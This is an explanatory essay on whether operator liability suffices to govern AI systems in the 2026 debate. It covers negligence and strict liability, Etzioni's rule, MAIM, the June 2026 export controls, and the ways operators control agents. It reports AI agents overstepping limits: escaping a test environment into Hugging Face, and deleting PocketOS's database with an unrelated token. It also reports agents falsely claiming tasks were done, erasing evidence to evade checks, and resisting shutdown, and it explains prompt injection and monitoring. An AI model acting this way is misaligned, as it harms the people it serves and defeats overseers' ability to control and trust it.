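# Can operators control AI systems, and is operator liability enough?

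## The argument for holding the operator responsible

Operator liability makes whoever runs an artificial intelligence (AI) system legally responsible for the harm it causes. Some people in AI policy think this rule is enough. They see an AI system as a program under human control, more like accounting software than a strategic weapon. They argue that governments do not need to license AI systems, test them before release or limit what companies may build, as long as the right person pays when something goes wrong. Critics reply that some harms are too large for anyone to pay for, and that people who use AI to do damage on purpose will disappear before anyone can sue them.

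The idea of holding operators responsible goes back to at least 2017, and it became a central issue in American politics in September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic then called for slower development and government safety standards. Officials around President Trump answered that the companies already had every reason to be careful, because existing law would hold them liable for harm. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, described the policy as a bet that the threat of lawsuits will keep AI companies honest.

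### The parties and the kinds of liability

A wholesaler might let an AI agent handle its invoices. The agent is built around a model, a very large file of numbers that a company has tuned on data until software running it can read and write text. On its own, a model only produces output for somebody to look at. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, in this case the wholesaler's mailbox, accounting package and bank, so that it can carry out a task in many steps without anyone approving each one. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide for businesses by the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that an agent is only useful if it has access, which means credentials, accounts and sometimes payment details. The wholesaler's agent, for example, needs the bank login to pay invoices.

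The developer is the company that trained the model. The operator is the wholesaler, which decided to give this job to an agent, handed over the logins and required a person to approve any payment above, say, £5,000. The user is the bookkeeper who types "clear the backlog before Friday". In a one-person business, the operator and the user are the same person. When a developer runs its own model, for instance in a test, it is also the operator, which explains much of the confusion in the 2026 debate.

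Here the operator is the person or organisation that runs an AI system and sets its task, permissions and supervision. The word has at least three other meanings. In the EU AI Act it covers providers, importers, distributors and others, and the party that runs the system is called the "deployer". In Anthropic's documents an operator is a customer who builds something on the company's models (a "developer" in OpenAI's documents), so a software firm selling an invoice product would be one even if it never touched the wholesaler's books. In ordinary speech the operator is the person at the controls, in this case the bookkeeper.

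Now suppose the agent cannot match a bill because the order number is missing. It finds the password to the supplier's customer portal in an old email, logs in, and looks up the number, but in the process corrupts the supplier's records for a dozen other customers. This is an out-of-scope action because nobody at the wholesaler told the agent to do it or allowed it to. The supplier wants compensation. Liability is the legal duty to answer for such a loss, usually by paying damages.

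Under a negligence rule, the supplier has to show that the wholesaler was careless. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, a report on a discussion at the Congressional Internet Caucus, says such a claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, an injury that the law recognises, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. If the wholesaler did everything a sensible firm would have done, it owes nothing and the supplier bears the loss. Under strict liability, the supplier only has to show that the agent caused the damage, and the wholesaler pays however careful it was. Stanciuc reports that a draft bill by Representative Lori Trahan would similarly make developers responsible for harm even where they had taken reasonable care.

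Product liability, a related body of law, holds whoever makes or sells a product responsible if it is defective or comes without adequate warnings. Several of the American officials had this in mind when they spoke of liability. The European Union has taken the same approach, and its strict product-liability rules start on 9 December 2026, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

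### The argument in steps

No single speaker has laid the argument out in full, but every part of it has defenders. It runs like this:

1. An AI system is a program. It owns nothing and answers to no court, so the law has to act on people.
2. Somebody runs every copy of the program.
3. That person can prevent the harm, through the choice of task, permissions and supervision, or by not running the program at all.
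4. If that person has to pay for the harm, he or she will take enough care to prevent it.
5. So no further rules are needed.

Crooked Timber's *If a chatbot prompt like ‘find Australian medicine statistics’* (2026) uses the history of computing to argue that AI is a program like any other. In the 1960s, according to the article, "the computer made a mistake" was a common excuse, until people learned to look for the bad data or badly written code behind it. When outages at the telecoms companies Telstra and Optus left many Australians unable to reach the emergency number, nobody blamed the computers. The article argues for the same attitude to AI agents.

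Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center want the law to treat AI systems roughly as medieval English law treated dogs. A dog's owner is liable for it even though it has a will of its own and nobody programmed it. Operators would likewise be liable for their agents, even though nobody writes an agent's behaviour line by line. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* introduces the proposal with the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was launched to help people run small businesses and told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Under the proposal, the city would be liable for the chatbot, although no one at City Hall had coded that answer.

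The comparison makes the "it's only a tool" premise look less important than its supporters and critics suppose. The law can hold owners liable for things that are not tools, but liability cannot produce useful caution in someone who could not have prevented the harm or who will never have to pay. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claims that operators can prevent harm and will have to pay for it, and those claims hold only under four conditions.

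The operator must have *control*, meaning the ability to prevent the harm. An operator may be able to steer the system, so that it does the job and stays within bounds, or may only be able to refrain, by withholding the bank login or leaving the agent switched off. An operator who can refrain may be unable to steer, even when the agent follows its instructions. Oren Etzioni, the computer scientist whose rule for AI operators is discussed below, gave the example of a person who asks an agent to cut hard-disk use by 20 percent and loses a PhD thesis that had no backup. Crooked Timber is more pessimistic about steering than most supporters of liability, and calls it naive to expect "guardrails" to hold a program whose purpose is to get around obstacles. It argues that in most cases the only remedy is to give up some of what makes agents useful, such as logging in to sites and making payments.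 Liability would still work, by making companies consider whether to run an agent at all. But the result would be fewer agents, whereas most people who favour the operator rule hope it will make agents more careful.

A court must have *proof* of who was responsible. For the invoice agent, this means showing that the agent corrupted the records, that the wholesaler operated the agent, and, if the rule is negligence, that the damage resulted from something the wholesaler should have done differently. The court is judging the operator's conduct, so it matters less that nobody can read the reason for an agent's act out of the hundreds of billions of numbers in a large model. Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said at the panel that Keith covered, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Proof is harder in a case that Weinstock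 describes, in which an agent splits a task among thousands of subordinate agents and no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions afterwards.

*Solvency* is the ability to pay. If the supplier loses £50,000, the wholesaler pays and takes more care with passwords in old emails. If the loss is £500 million and the wholesaler owns £2 million, a court can take only £2 million, so the wholesaler has no more to fear from that loss than from one of £2 million. Economists call a party that can't pay the full amount judgment-proof.

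The injured party must also be able to find the operator and bring a claim, a condition called *reach*. Somebody runs every copy of a program, almost by definition, but the supplier may not be able to learn who. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, then alter it and run it anywhere. The Harvard proposal sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them, and it includes a category for the equivalent of ownerless animals. Medieval law tolerated foxes and had people kill wolves, without looking for somebody to sue.

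Control supports the claim that the operator can prevent the harm, while proof, solvency and reach support the claim that the operator will expect to pay. The conclusion that no further rules are needed requires more than either claim, because all four conditions must hold for every kind of serious harm. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, objects to this inference in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He supports making AI companies pay, but says that the attack on regulation "simply doesn't follow". He also quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who replied to supporters of the liability approach that somebody still has to write new law for AI or work out how the old law applies to it.

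Marcus is right as a matter of logic. Operator liability may work for invoice errors but fail for a cyberattack on a hospital, and its success with the first is no evidence that it will work for the second. But critics of liability tend to forget that if one condition fails for one class of harm, operator liability may still be the best rule for all the others.

### From Etzioni's rule to the debate of 2026

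*How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Etzioni, 2017) proposed a short set of rules for AI in the New York Times. One of them, which Etzioni repeated in a later article for a computing magazine, *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, is that an AI system is subject to "the full gamut of laws that apply to its human operator". Under this rule, operators cannot excuse illegal behavior by saying that the AI did it. Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was replying to Elon Musk, who had urged American governors to regulate AI "before it's too late". Etzioni thought Musk was confusing science with science fiction, but he did see valid concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy.

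People who repeat Etzioni's rule often omit that he thought it was insufficient and that he never confined responsibility to the operator. The later article opens by calling government regulation necessary to prevent harm, and lists the operator rule with four others, including a ban on AI weapons and a requirement that AI systems disclose that they are not human. He wanted existing agencies to regulate applications of AI but not research. Just after naming the human operator as responsible, he spoke of "the owner, operator, or builder". He wrote that the owner of a driverless car is immediately responsible for a crash, and that the manufacturer shares responsibility to the extent that a defect caused it. He trusted existing law to determine each party's share.

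Nine years later, David Sacks revived the argument and used it to oppose new regulation. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to "pace the frontier". Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and had been Trump's AI czar until May, told him the next day to go ahead. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI should stop pretending to need "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", and he gave them a selfish reason for caution: "You face massive product-liability exposure if your products enable a truly damaging cyberattack." In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said, "If you can't control it, then don't do it." By 16 September he had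 told a Politico event that developers would be "liable" if problems arose and that new regulation was unnecessary, according to an agency report in Mint.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. He said the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", and urged Congress not to grant AI companies the liability exemption he said they were seeking. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* gives background that only partly supports his claim about the companies. OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI, but Amodei's essay asked for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations between companies. Sacks and others understood this as a request about antitrust law, and it would not have protected anyone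 from a claim for damages. *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent later told CNBC that the Hugging Face breach was the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" and that the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that if the AI companies really had no way to contain their experiments, then "we have to shut the labs down", and he spoke of civil and possibly criminal liabilities. He didn't believe they were so helpless, and said that a company that thinks a product is unsafe is entirely able not to launch it. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) quotes him on regulation: "we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it." Earlier that month, he had said that no new laws were needed at all, according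 to Business Today. Huang has a commercial stake in the matter, since Nvidia sells the chips on which the labs train their models and now owns Hugging Face.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson came closest to Etzioni's original rule. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, he promised to resist "this anthropomorphising of these tools" for as long as he held the job. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct*, he also claimed that AI companies had described systems as acting beyond human control when later reviews of the audit trails showed them carrying out instructions. Whether that claim is true depends on what the logs show. Ferguson wanted to use existing legal tools, and suggested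 that the FTC's power to act against companies that fail to disclose data breaches could extend to AI developers. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he allowed that new powers might be worth considering if product-liability and consumer-protection law proved insufficient.

All four men assume that companies can control AI systems, but they mean different things by control. Ferguson claims that the systems did what people told them to do. Sacks, Bessent and Huang rely mostly on a company's ability to slow down, or to decline to build or launch a system. Their claim is much easier to defend, and it would remain true even if Ferguson were wrong about the logs, but it also proves less. If a company can control a system only by holding back, then taking enough care means not running it, and Sacks, at least, did not want that. In the same CBS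 interview, he said that China would race ahead if America paused all development, and that he wanted to proceed safely.

They also differ on who should be liable. Bessent says creators. Sacks says developers, and his example of a product that "enables" a cyberattack would make a developer liable even when a stranger gave the instruction. Ferguson points to whoever tells the tool what to do, which has been interpreted in different ways. The Reuters report took him to mean developers who instruct agents, while the summary of *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) places accountability with "human operators". His record favours the second reading. In 2024, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool capable of producing fake reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because third parties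 could use a general-purpose tool to deceive people stretched the agency's authority. As chairman, he had the order vacated. His dissent is hard to reconcile with holding a developer liable for a cyberattack that someone else ordered, as Sacks's example would.

The disagreement did not surface in September because OpenAI had both built and run the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it was the responsible company under every formula. The FTC has since opened an investigation that covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC had taken no formal action against either company by early November.

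The two tests give different answers for the invoice agent. Under Ferguson's, the supplier would claim against the wholesaler, who will protest that it never told the agent to log in to anybody's portal. Under Bessent's, the supplier would claim against the developer, which is easy to find and has money but had no control over which passwords were in the mailbox. Four leading regulators said in November that organisations deploying agents remain responsible for their use (Poultney, 2026, *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*). Similarly, one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, as Dickinson Wright notes, although a contract between those two does not normally bind a supplier who never signed it. Under Crooked Timber's proposal, the supplier would not have to choose whom to claim against. Where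 nobody can tell whether the person who gave the prompt or the company that made the software was at fault, each would owe the full amount, and they could argue afterwards about how to split it.

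## Whether AI is ordinary software or a strategic weapon

Governments treat software and weapons differently, so a lot seems to depend on which of the two AI is. Anyone may write and sell an accounting program, subject to the same product and consumer rules as other companies. If the program loses a customer's records, the customer can sue. Governments control weapons before they cause harm. They decide who may own a missile and which countries may buy one, keep the designs secret, and threaten to retaliate if other states attack. Lawsuits play almost no part, since a foreign army will not appear in court and damages could not make up for the loss of a city.

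Supporters of operator liability therefore favor the view that AI is ordinary software. But the best-known argument for that view does not conclude that lawsuits are enough. Most of the best-known argument for treating AI as a strategic weapon is about systems that nobody has built yet.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the software view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They still consider AI important, and put it in the same class as electricity and the internet.

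Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence comes from the way organisations adopt technology. Companies are slow to hand over dangerous decisions, and a system has to do well on minor jobs before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before putting it in charge of anything important. They also doubt that AI will become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. If they are right, staying in charge would be far easier than with a superhuman machine.

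They borrow methods for day-to-day control from older branches of engineering. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, and give it only the access its task requires, which security engineers call least privilege. The wholesaler in the previous section could have let its agent read new invoices but not the old emails, where it found the supplier's password.

This is probably the best support for the claim that operators can prevent harm. It is much weaker support for the claim that no further rules are needed, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not believe. They give the companies that build and run AI systems the main responsibility for preventing accidents. They expect market forces to be enough in many cases, but want safety regulation to fill the gaps. They think liability suits AI better than trying to work out the risks in advance, but they also see serious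 problems with it, because the cause of a harm may be uncertain and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful work.

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, but that leaves open how strictly governments should regulate it. Cars, aircraft and medical devices are all normal technologies, and governments license, inspect or approve all of them. In one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples, the driverless-car company Cruise, which had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, fell behind largely because it lost its licence. They oppose "drastic" measures, such as requiring a licence to build a powerful model, but a review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not claim that AI cannot be a weapon.

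### AI as a cause of war

The fullest statement of the weapon view is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. It is about superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. It argues that a state with sole control of such a system could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might even find a way to escape nuclear retaliation. The rivals could not rely on that state's promises to behave well, so Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect them to threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeds, by anything from a cyberattack to bombing the data centres.

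They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM depends on stopping a project early, as the United States has tried to do with Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is practical because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, security at most AI labs is lax, and the supply of the best chips is easy to interrupt. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation builds the next.

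In the essay, Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critics. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that any state could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. David Abecassis worried that a recursion might be over in days or weeks, before a rival could act. They answer that most projections have it lasting months or years. Iskander Rehman and colleagues objected that a threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja respond with a more modest claim, that MAIM would be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence, because it could push a determined rival towards less risky methods and give states some years to reach an agreement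 they can verify.

Hendrycks and Khoja have the most trouble answering Jason Ross Arnold's objection, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), that states cannot reliably see how far their rivals have got. They agree that this makes conflict more likely, but say that any race to superintelligence carries the same danger, with or without MAIM. That may be true, but MAIM depends more than most policies on states seeing the progress that would trigger a response. Hendrycks and Khoja propose data centre inspections and ways to verify where chips are, but rival states would first have to accept both.

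Even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right about all of this, it has little bearing on who should pay when an invoice agent corrupts a supplier's records. They are writing about a few enormous projects and about restraining states. They also describe a weapon that might escape the control of whoever built it, and say that superintelligence "would not be a mere tool". Part of their case for treating AI as a matter of war and peace therefore contradicts the assumption, made by supporters of operator liability, that operators can control AI systems.

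### The nuclear comparison

Amodei compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Huang rejected the comparison when speaking to a class at Stanford, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. He said a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and he recommends them to his family, but "I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". He prefers to compare AI with cars. In an Associated Press interview carried by Japan Today in June 2026, he said people once blamed cars for killing children, until society built sidewalks and crosswalks and stopped letting children play in the street.

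Huang is right that a graphics card is not a bomb, but Amodei was not worried about individual graphics cards. Training a leading model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, so a large shipment of advanced chips is more like a shipment of centrifuges for enriching uranium. That comparison might justify controls on chips, but it doesn't settle what kind of thing a finished model is, which differs from both a chip and a bomb.

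The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is weakest on purpose and civilian use. A warhead has one use, while a model that can find a security flaw in a hospital's network is as useful to the hospital's own staff as to an attacker. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 sequel by Kapoor and Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that automated tools have been better than people at finding such flaws for years. Anyone could download many of these tools, and defenders came to use them routinely. For accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor think nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. Countries never raced to build the most dangerous reactors, because the harm from an accident fell close to home and turned the public against the industry. The comparison is reasonable, but it is an odd one for opponents of regulation to adopt, since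 governments regulate reactor safety rather than leaving it to lawsuits.

Nuclear weapons are also easier to keep scarce than AI models. Nine states have them, and Kapoor and Narayanan say that limiting their spread was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Training a model takes scarce chips, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy. The main techniques are public, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that rivals, especially states, can match the leading models within months. They conclude that restrictions can delay the spread of AI capabilities only briefly, and that governments should use that time to protect hospitals, schools and power grids.

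This is a good argument against relying on export controls, but it also applies to operator liability, because someone who has copied a model onto a private computer can ignore both an export licence and a lawsuit.

AI may be harder to detect than nuclear weapons. Seismographs can pick up an underground nuclear test on the other side of the world, and inspectors can measure uranium. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what is running inside it, which is much of the problem for MAIM. After a cyberattack, investigators may also struggle to tell whether an AI agent or a person carried it out, and on whose behalf.

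How quickly an AI system does harm depends on who is using it. Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument for calm is that organisations take years to adopt new technology, but they admit in the sequel that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to catch up. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites and search engines. An attack by AI agents could do its damage well before a court, or even the operator, found out. Such an attack would rarely be as destructive or as hard to reverse as a nuclear explosion, though an attack on a hospital could kill people.

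OpenAI is treating its newest model partly as an ordinary product and partly as a possible weapon. On 1 September 2026, the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model, and it planned to include ordinary paying ChatGPT subscribers. The public version refuses requests for advanced hacking help, and OpenAI limits the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

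### The export controls of June 2026

In June 2026, the American government briefly applied export controls, a tool it also uses for weapons, to commercial AI models. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The order reportedly followed a warning from another American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anyone using the method could have made the models look for unknown security flaws and write code to exploit them.

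*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) reports that Lutnick, in a letter obtained by Reuters, gave the reason for the controls as possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. It could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everybody.

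The Commerce Department often sends private letters telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has mostly used these letters to keep chips and chip-making equipment from Chinese buyers who may be involved with weapons of mass destruction. It had never used one as broadly as the Anthropic letter, which relied instead on the department's powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might help foreign military intelligence. Lutnick therefore used the law on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and did not classify the models as weapons of mass destruction.

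Even on those grounds, the order was legally risky. According to Mayer Brown, it appeared to be the first to treat a model itself, rather than its source code or trained parameters, as a controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to cancel the order.

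The dispute ended before it could test much of this. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. The controls lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government relented after Anthropic added more safeguards.

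Shortly before the order, Kapoor and Narayanan had described "extraordinary" government interventions as those in which officials act on expected harms rather than past ones, put the burden on someone other than the wrongdoer, and bypass normal rulemaking. Lutnick's order did all three. In the same June interview, Huang put national security first but said that officials have to be "very specific about the risk" before they impose export controls. He also stressed the need for regulation and safety standards, which is hard to reconcile with his claim three months later that AI needs no new laws.

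The administration's position changed even more. In June it was worried enough about foreign spies to cut off most of the world from a leading model. In September its officials and advisers were saying that liability gave AI companies all the reason they needed to be careful. One sensible way to reconcile the two positions is that nobody can sue Russian military intelligence, so the government needs another tool. But anyone who argues this accepts that liability is not enough for at least one kind of serious harm.

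When the order came, Anthropic could quickly shut down both models worldwide, but it could not quickly limit them to the users the government approved of. In the previous section's terms, it could refrain much more easily than it could steer. It could shut the models down only because they ran on computers it controlled. If people had already downloaded Mythos, the order could not have recalled it.

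### Two mistakes about labels

Malware can be used as a weapon. The computer worm Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, a job that might otherwise have taken bombs. It is a counterexample to the argument, which some people make, that AI cannot be a weapon because it is just a program.

Governments can also make the opposite mistake and treat a useful program as a weapon. American officials once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act for releasing some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The officials were wrong because the restrictions would have done the public far more harm than good, and that would have been equally true if encryption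 had been hardware. It makes sense to judge AI restrictions by the same test, weighing their harm against their benefit, and the answer may differ between uses of a single model. For example, export controls would not help the supplier whose records the wholesaler's agent corrupted. That supplier could claim damages, but such a claim would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

Even if AI is not a weapon, its operators may be unable to control it, because danger and control are separate matters. Nuclear warheads are extremely dangerous, but armies control them very tightly. The trading programs that probably contributed to the "Flash Crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in American share prices, were ordinary commercial software. Although the firms running them had good financial reasons to avoid a crash, regulators decided afterwards that markets needed new circuit breakers, which halt trading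 when prices move too far.

An AI agent can be ordinary software and still act outside the scope of its task. Suppose a company asks an agent to look for security flaws in the company's own network, and the agent breaks into a supplier's systems along the way. Whether a court called the agent a weapon or an office assistant, it would need to know what access the agent had and who was watching it to judge if the company could have prevented the break-in.

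## What an operator can and cannot control

An AI agent is a program, but people wrote only part of it line by line. In the wholesaler's invoice agent, programmers wrote the software that opens the mailbox, passes each invoice to the model and turns the model's output into a login or a payment. If that software puts the date in the wrong column, a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. The model consists of numbers that its developer adjusted gradually until the output scored better on a huge range of examples and exercises, so it has no such line to correct. Researchers can link some patterns in those numbers to some kinds of behaviour, but nobody can read them and work out what the agent will do with next Tuesday's invoices.

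*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) contrasts agents with TurboTax, a tax program that fills in forms by fixed rules. An agent's behaviour is partly random, shifts as the user responds, and adapts to new circumstances, so two runs of the same job may go differently. A successful test is therefore good evidence that later runs will go well, but not proof.

Operators can therefore control the ordinary software around the model exactly, but they can only influence the model.

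### The operator's means of control

The easiest way for an operator to control an agent is through the task instruction. The wholesaler can write "never log in to another company's website", and a good model will usually comply. But nothing enforces the instruction. The model receives it as text, along with the emails and invoices the agent is handling, and only the model's training gives one piece of text priority over another. A fraudster can therefore write an instruction into an invoice, such as "send future payments to this new account", and hope that the agent follows it. Security engineers call this prompt injection.

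Permissions still apply when the model makes a mistake. If the agent's login lets it prepare payments but not send them, the bank will refuse to send one whatever the model produces. But someone has to work out which permissions the job requires, and the agent will get stuck whenever it needs one they left out. Some services also offer only full access or none. And permissions can't prevent harm within the permitted range, so an agent allowed to pay any bill under £5,000 could still pay fifty fake ones.

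The wholesaler could also isolate the agent by running it on a separate machine that has no stray passwords and connects only to the systems needed for the job. This takes some setup, and the agent can't do useful work that depends on other connections. Isolation can fail against a very capable agent, as it did in July when OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that studies AI models together with the companies that build them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls it a "losing battle" to focus only on securing test environments, because agents will be much more capable in six months. She was talking about agents with the skills and the tendency to look for security holes. An invoice agent may have neither, but the wholesaler can't be sure of that from the outside.

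An approval step, such as the wholesaler's rule about payments above £5,000, can catch mistakes that nobody thought to forbid. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to draft a reply to a customer's complaint. The company has connected the agent to its customer records and outgoing mail, and the maker of the application has set it to send without confirmation. If the reply discloses private information, the agent sends it before anyone has read it. But approval takes time and attention, and somebody who has clicked "yes" two hundred times that morning probably won't read the next request closely.

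Logs help the wholesaler find the damage, repair it and show a court what happened, though they don't prevent damage by themselves. They should record what the bank and the accounting package did, because an agent's own report may be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues of agents in a live test environment, found that agents sometimes reported completing a task when they hadn't. The agent also shouldn't be able to alter the log. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR documented an agent that designed an exploit to erase itself after running, which would have avoided a check on the system's files.

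Monitoring means checking the agent's actions while the operator can still intervene. A simple program can halt the agent after its tenth payment in an hour, or a second AI model can read every step and flag the unusual ones. A stricter monitor misses fewer problems but delays more legitimate work with false alarms.

Finally, the operator can stop the system. This limits the damage but doesn't undo it, and it may leave a job half done, such as a payment sent but not recorded in the accounts. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* reports on a proposal, made after the Hugging Face attack, to require companies to be able to shut down their models at short notice. It warns that this could be hard, because models have already tried to copy themselves elsewhere or disable the switch. An ordinary operator can more simply cancel the agent's passwords at the bank and the mailbox.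 That works even if the agent is still running, provided the operator knows which passwords it has.

### What only the developer can change

The wholesaler can't retrain a model it rents over the internet. The developer chooses the training material and exercises. These shape tendencies that matter to the wholesaler, such as whether the model stops at an obstacle or looks for a way around it, and how much weight it gives instructions in a stranger's email.

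The developer also builds in refusals and runs further checks on its own computers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company guards against cyber abuse by training the model to refuse certain requests, using classifiers (separate programs that look for signs of abuse) while the model is running, and searching for abuse afterwards. Checks like these can make a large difference. In Anthropic's tests of a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, prompt injection succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without the company's safeguards and in 0.5 percent with them, as VentureBeat reported from the model's system card (the developer's report on a new model's behaviour and risks).

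The developer also controls updates. An update can remove a fault from every agent that uses the model or introduce a new fault, so the operator has to repeat its tests after each update. Open-weight models are an exception. An operator that downloads one can retrain it and keep the same version for as long as it likes, but has to supply the safeguards that the developer would otherwise run.

The company that builds the application is often separate from both the developer and the operator. The best-known accident of spring 2026 involved four companies. Brinsa argues that the word "developer" is too imprecise for deciding liability, because a model maker, an application company, a systems integrator and a business customer may each control part of what the agent does.

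### The loss of PocketOS's database

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page), an agent deleted its production database, which held its customers' live bookings. PocketOS's founder described the incident a day later (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent came from Cursor, which makes programming tools, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes, when it had a problem with a credential.

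The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the command without requiring confirmation, erasing the live data and the backups in nine seconds.

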